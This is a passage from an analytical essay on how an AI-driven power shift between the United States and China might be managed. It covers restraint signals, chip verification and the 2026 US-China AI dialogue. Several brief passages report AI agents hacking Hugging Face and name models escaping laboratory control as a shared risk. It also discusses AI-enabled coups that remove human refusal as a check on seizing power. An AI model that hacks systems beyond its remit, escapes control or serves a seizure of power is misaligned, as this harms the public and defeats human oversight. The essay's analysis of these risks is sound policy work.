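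| Reducible costs | Falls now, but good behaviour recovers it | Assets held by a third party | The stake may be too small |

A small version of their model shows why paying a sunk cost can't prove restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive United States would gain 60 from dominating its rival later. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80 because it would also keep its chance of dominance. An aggressive government would therefore pay any fee that a restrained one would.

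Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 60, since an aggressive government would then lose by trampling. Both kinds of government would keep the promise, so it would not reveal which kind is in power. Reducible costs work the same way. Patell and Guest show that either signal can separate the two kinds only if an aggressive government thinks leaving its advantage unused would be worse than a preventive war, perhaps because the rival might catch up.

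They derive a simple limit for the type-shift problem. Let c be the rival's loss from a preventive war, V the harm it would suffer if trampled, and p the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive in time to use its advantage. The rival will hold back only if p is no greater than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, it will attack when it puts the chance above 20 percent. The formula assumes that a newly aggressive government would trample the rival. If the penalty were large enough to deter the most aggressive government that could plausibly take office, a change of leaders would not matter.

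### Measures that could start now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. Regular diplomacy could keep reassuring the rival as governments change, although private assurances are easy to give. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

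Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president can start limited hostilities, report them within 48 hours and continue for 60 days. An earlier reform bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might use no soldiers and end within hours, so a new law would need careful wording to cover one. New rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival, who might read them as a sign that such weapons are on the way.

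### Removing the option to attack

A stronger approach would make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed for dominance or that refuse to help with it even when the US government asks.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no others are hidden. A restricted model with general scientific ability could still produce threatening weapons, and it might help build an unrestricted successor. Fixing a model's values across many generations would prevent an unrestricted successor, but it could also make a mistake in those values permanent.

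*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers three more speculative mechanisms, all far outside normal American policy.

- **Escrow.** The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. A much richer United States might accept the loss, or attack the host at the same moment.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A system that has to recognise an attack is easy to deceive, so Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace, might be easier to agree on. The shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since a rival would still fear the rest.
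- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

Automatic penalties need a trigger that both sides trust. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that run on a blockchain, finds that software can carry out a penalty without human help but that neither party can be the one to report a violation. A third party has to decide, for example, whether one country has invaded another, so the agreement is only as reliable as that third party's judgment.

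### How sure the rival has to be

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint looks very hard if a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They find it feasible under more realistic uncertainty. The measures only have to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack until it catches up or its position otherwise improves.

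The 20 percent limit from the example above shows how much this uncertainty helps. Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 40 percent chance that a dominant United States would trample them. If they were certain that it would become dominant, they would attack. If they thought there was a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent, and they would wait. If both of those chances rose to 90 percent, the risk would be about 32 percent. To bring it back under the limit, American measures would have to cut the chance of being trampled from 40 percent to below about 25 percent.

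Restraint measures are therefore most likely to work when dominance looks unlikely, which is also when Washington has the least reason to accept them. By the time rivals consider dominance almost certain, the required assurances may be too large for Congress to approve or too complex to set up in time.

### AI systems as enforcers

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short online essay, proposes that AI could solve the commitment problem, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Individuals can make binding contracts because the state punishes those who break them, and the American states bound themselves by creating a federal government. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to hold them to their agreements. An AI system that controlled weapons and reliably followed an agreed set of rules might become that institution. Governments would then give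 up their independent military power in return for a guaranteed share of the gains.

The scheme requires that AI systems can construct such a deal and that people trust them. The essay considers several ways the first condition could fail. A country might have bound itself in advance never to bargain. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, and one side might secretly sabotage a successor AI that they trained together. The essay answers that the two sides need only enough verification to make a deal better than the alternative. AI systems could inspect each other, train a successor jointly or keep weights in joint custody, none of which human negotiators can do with each other's minds.

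Leaders would by then trust AI to run much of their armies and economies, and those same systems could explain why a deal was better than war. The essay predicts that small agreements would quickly grow into larger ones. It also acknowledges the danger that leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could permanently divide the world among themselves.

A reader objected that rising stakes might make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before any agreement. Another comment asked for an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk of one side taking everything. These objections are strong, because the essay concedes that deals and trust could be slow to build and that one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. The two sides are also unlikely to have equally capable AI. The country that is behind would have to trust an enforcer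 that was probably built mostly by its rival and that it may not be able to inspect.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A machine that could bind a government to a treaty could also bind it to a threat, and if two governments each made a threat they could not withdraw, both would be worse off than before.

More modest versions would limit what AI agents can do. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose agents that obey their users but refuse to break a named treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes these agents as reasoning about possible violations before they act, and questions whether an AI system can really reflect on a legal issue and decide it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a method that does not depend on trusting the agent, which must supply a mathematical proof that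 its action complies with the agreement for a separate program to check. This suits precise terms, such as a limit on a payment, but a promise to respect another country's sovereignty is much harder to write as a formula.

### Checking chips and data centres

Limits on computing power are easier to check than intentions, and a leader could accept them before it became dominant. In the three-step version of the bargaining example, slowing the shift was just enough to keep the peace. A verified cap on AI chips could similarly slow an AI-driven shift, and a rival that detected a violation early would have time before it mattered.

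Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into monitoring declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They judge the first two feasible with current technology. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements could monitor declared sites, and an operator could cut the power if doubts remained. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

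Hidden chips are the weak point. Using public sources, Epoch AI found the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments with spies and inspectors could do better, but satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about eight times the computing power of 10,000 H100s.

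Better algorithms make hidden sites harder to detect, because a smaller site can then do what used to take a large one. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, and satellites might well miss a site that small. A limit on chips would therefore protect a rival for a few years at most, unless the two governments kept lowering the limit and found other ways to detect small sites.

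*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers ways to verify limits on the research itself, and warns that publishing detailed methods could also help people evade them. Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, so limits on it are probably harder to enforce.

Export controls may produce some of the tools needed to verify an international AI agreement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, which they think the United States could put in place in about a year. Washington would build these tools to keep chips from China, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. China would then have to be able to run comparable checks on American data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical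 feasibility, not whether any government would let a rival's inspectors in.

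## Shared values and domestic politics in an AI-driven shift

A government that lets a rival's inspectors into its data centres needs some trust in the rival, or enough strength at home to survive the criticism. British leaders found it easier to concede to the United States because many Britons had come to see Americans as kin. The Soviet Union broke up quietly in part because many of its officials gained from it. The United States and China have little such kinship. Americans choose their government in competitive elections, while the Communist Party has ruled China without them since 1949. Schake's explanation of the British case therefore gives no reason to expect an easy handover in either direction. But Britain also settled with tsarist Russia in 1907, partly because both were wary of Germany, so a large enough common danger might make up for the lack of shared values.

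### What the two publics think

Hostility eased somewhat in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 77 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China that spring, down from 81 percent a year earlier, and 33 percent called it an enemy, down from 42 percent. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey the same year, 53 percent favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 percent in 2024. A yearly survey by Tsinghua University in Beijing also found Chinese respondents warming to the United States, though their average rating was only about 2.4 out of 5.

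A 13-point change in one year is much faster than the growth of shared identity that Kupchan describes, and it could reverse as quickly. Chinese respondents may also be guarded with pollsters.

People can also like a country without accepting that it should lead. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore seem to want both caution and first place. In a 2019 Pew survey, about 61 percent wanted the United States to remain the only military superpower, and 36 percent would have accepted another country becoming as strong. A politician who accepted military parity could have appealed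 to a sizeable minority, at least before the AI race.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping has made the Thucydides Trap part of his diplomacy with Donald Trump. In Beijing in May, he wondered aloud whether the two countries could overcome a drift towards war (de Guzman 2026, *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap*). The presidents agreed there to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Cao 2026, *'Looming dangers' under China-US ties*) and to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) welcomed the talks as a way to learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

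In September, Xi answered his own question at the White House arrival ceremony: "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thinks this may have been the most consequential sentence of the visit. Xi also said that China's national rejuvenation and making America great again could go hand in hand.

China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said that the first session of the AI talks took place during the trade consultations just before the September summit. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". Berkowitz's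 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

The incident channel still lacks public rules. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) that the November round settle these points, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it doesn't. The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union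 promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place, as there was no public confirmation by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On 10 November he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither side's account mentions a separate session on AI. Five days later, Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

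The Shenzhen meeting produced a statement on military AI, though only one side has described it in detail. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The readout from China's state news agency (Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments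 included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of force but is less well documented.

### A danger that starts in the rivals' own laboratories

The two governments do fear some of the same things. In September Bessent named runaway AI agents and non-state actors as risks to discuss, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He had in mind a recent case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yuyuan Tantian also gives models escaping control as its main example of an incident to report.

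But loss of control differs from the danger that brought Britain and the United States together, which came from a third country, Germany. Settling quarrels in the Americas let Britain move ships closer to Germany, and American strength later helped to defeat Germany. An AI system could escape from an American or a Chinese laboratory, and an American lead makes China safer from that only if the Americans are also more careful.

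Terrorism is closer to a shared outside enemy, and the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. But Chinese firms win influence by releasing strong models that anyone can download, so tight controls to keep AI from terrorists would hurt them more than American firms that keep their best models private. Bessent also sees Chinese models as part of the threat. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" ones used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

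A calculation shows why a common danger might lead states to agree on safety rules without settling which state leads in AI. Suppose first place in AI is worth 100 to a state and second place 40, and China gives itself a 25 percent chance of winning an open race. If nothing goes wrong, the expected value of the race to China is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55. But suppose there is also a probability q that the race ends in a loss of control that leaves both states with nothing.

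If safety rules removed the danger without changing the odds of winning, China's expected payoff would still be 55. Racing without rules is worth 55 × (1 − q), where q is the probability of the danger, so China should prefer the rules whenever q is above zero. A settlement that guaranteed China second place would be worth 40, so China should choose it over racing without rules only if q is above about 27 percent. If China thinks q is 10 percent, it should therefore want the rules but refuse the settlement.

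Rules usually change the odds of winning. With a 75 percent chance of winning, the United States has an expected payoff of 85 from a race in which nothing goes wrong. If the rules cut its chance to 60 percent, that payoff would fall to 76, and it should accept them only if q is above about 11 percent. Trump gave a similar reason in September for his reluctance to add new guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

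During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968, but the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

### Looking for acceptance of a lower rank

Sceptics predicted the September result fairly well. Before the summit, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, published its fellows' expectations in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, hotline or framework for future talks, because Beijing cared most about protecting the Party and the two sides defined risk differently. Elly Rostoum saw little appetite for cooperation on cybersecurity, and thought a mid-2010s deal between the two countries to stop hacking each other was pretty much gone. Emily Otto was more hopeful about loss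 of control of AI, which she thought either country would frantically try to stop. She wanted the United States to lead by example by forbidding its laboratories to fully automate their research.

Chinese analysts have doubts too. Cao reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, told a conference in June that he was "not that rosy about the future because the structural forces are still working".

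American restrictions on technology continued throughout. In September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months and left the dispute over technology controls for later talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while it tried to build its own.

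The best evidence of American acceptance is Trump's language about status. According to Xinhua, he called both countries very strong at the Shenzhen meeting and said they should jointly lead the world towards peace and stability. In October 2025 he had described a meeting with Xi as "the G2". This language treats China almost as an equal, and James Lewis of CEPA thinks recognition as a peer is one of Xi's main goals. But the concession gives up little, and a later president could easily withdraw it. The same administration also planned to reduce America's global role without accepting second place. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and its national security strategy that December said the United States would no longer hold up the whole world order but still wanted American technology and standards to lead in AI.

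On the Chinese side, some people care less about having the best model. Tony Chan, a former president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued in Caixin in November that Chinese AI should not focus too much on model rankings. However, China's slow orders for H200s suggest that it wants to stop depending on American chips. Beijing may tolerate being behind for now, but it has not announced that it would accept a permanent American lead.

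Leaders rarely announce that they accept decline. Lord Selborne did not publicly declare his resolve never to quarrel with the United States, and Britain showed its acceptance most clearly by closing naval yards and withdrawing garrisons. The equivalent today would be lifting chip controls or letting a rival build more computing power without trying to catch up. The United States and China have done neither.

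### Who would lose from second place

The effects of second place would differ between groups within each country, and the likely losers have a great deal of influence.

| Group | In the United States, if China overtook it | In China, if the United States pulled far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI firms | Fewer foreign customers and lower valuations | Weaker models, though chipmakers might keep a protected home market |
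| Armed forces | Less freedom to operate in Asia | A weaker position over Taiwan |
| Ruling party | Blame at the next election | Damage to its promise of national rejuvenation |
| Workers | Fewer well-paid AI jobs, perhaps slower automation | Much the same |

AI firms have reasons to support safety rules, but few reasons to accept a lower rank for their country. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called for a slowdown in September, also warned that Chinese dominance in AI could threaten national security. Nvidia is different because it profits from selling to both sides. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei benefit from American export controls, which keep a stronger competitor out of their home market, so a settlement that lifted the controls could hurt them.

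American politicians of both parties have promised to keep the country first. Barack Obama told Congress in 2010, "I do not accept second place for the United States of America." Joe Biden said in 2021 that China would not become the world's leading country on his watch. The Chinese Communist Party can accept second place more easily, because China is already second and its leaders can describe that as a stage on the way to rejuvenation by 2049. They would find it much harder to admit that the gap had become permanent.

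Workers most resemble the taxpayers in the earlier colony example, who paid most of the cost and got nothing back. In 2025, half of American adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and the public relations firm Edelman found that 32 percent of Americans trusted AI, compared with 72 percent of people in China. Pressure to slow down is therefore likely to be stronger in the United States. Trump has dismissed it as the work of "very negative forces". If that pressure succeeded, the United States could lose ground even though its voters never decided to accept second place.

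### Could AI protect rulers from a Soviet ending?

The Soviet state collapsed partly because it could not stop its officials from stealing the assets they managed. AI that read every contract and bank transfer would make such theft much harder to hide, so officials would have more reason to stay loyal in a crisis. AI could also help rulers anticipate protests.

Rulers also depend on people who can refuse orders, as the KGB's special forces did in August 1991 when coup plotters told them to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a seizure of power has always required. An automated force loyal to the plotters would probably have carried out the 1991 order. The argument applies to elected leaders as well as the Chinese Communist Party.

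But such tools would not necessarily make a ruler refuse to give up power abroad. Gorbachev used concentrated power to let Eastern Europe go, and de Gaulle needed a stronger presidency to leave Algeria. A leader who no longer had to worry about generals or party rivals would be freer to accept or reject a settlement. AI would therefore make the outcome depend more on what a few people at the top wanted. It could also isolate those people, since officials who know that AI is used to grade their reports have a reason to write what scores well.

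### Years, not generations

The ideas behind Gorbachev's foreign policy took about three decades to reach the Soviet leadership, and British attitudes to the United States also changed over decades. If AI shifted power over twenty years, attitudes in Washington or Beijing might have time to change in a similar way. If the shift took five years, most of the people now in charge would still be in power or would have chosen their successors.

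OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls between the Chinese Communist Party's next congress, due in 2027, and the American presidential election in November 2028. Domestic politics can change much faster than identities, as the Portuguese coup of 1974 showed, but a sudden change could just as easily bring in someone less willing to compromise. Officials can build working relationships more quickly and predictably. At the September summit, the Chinese and American governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less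 on the two presidents.
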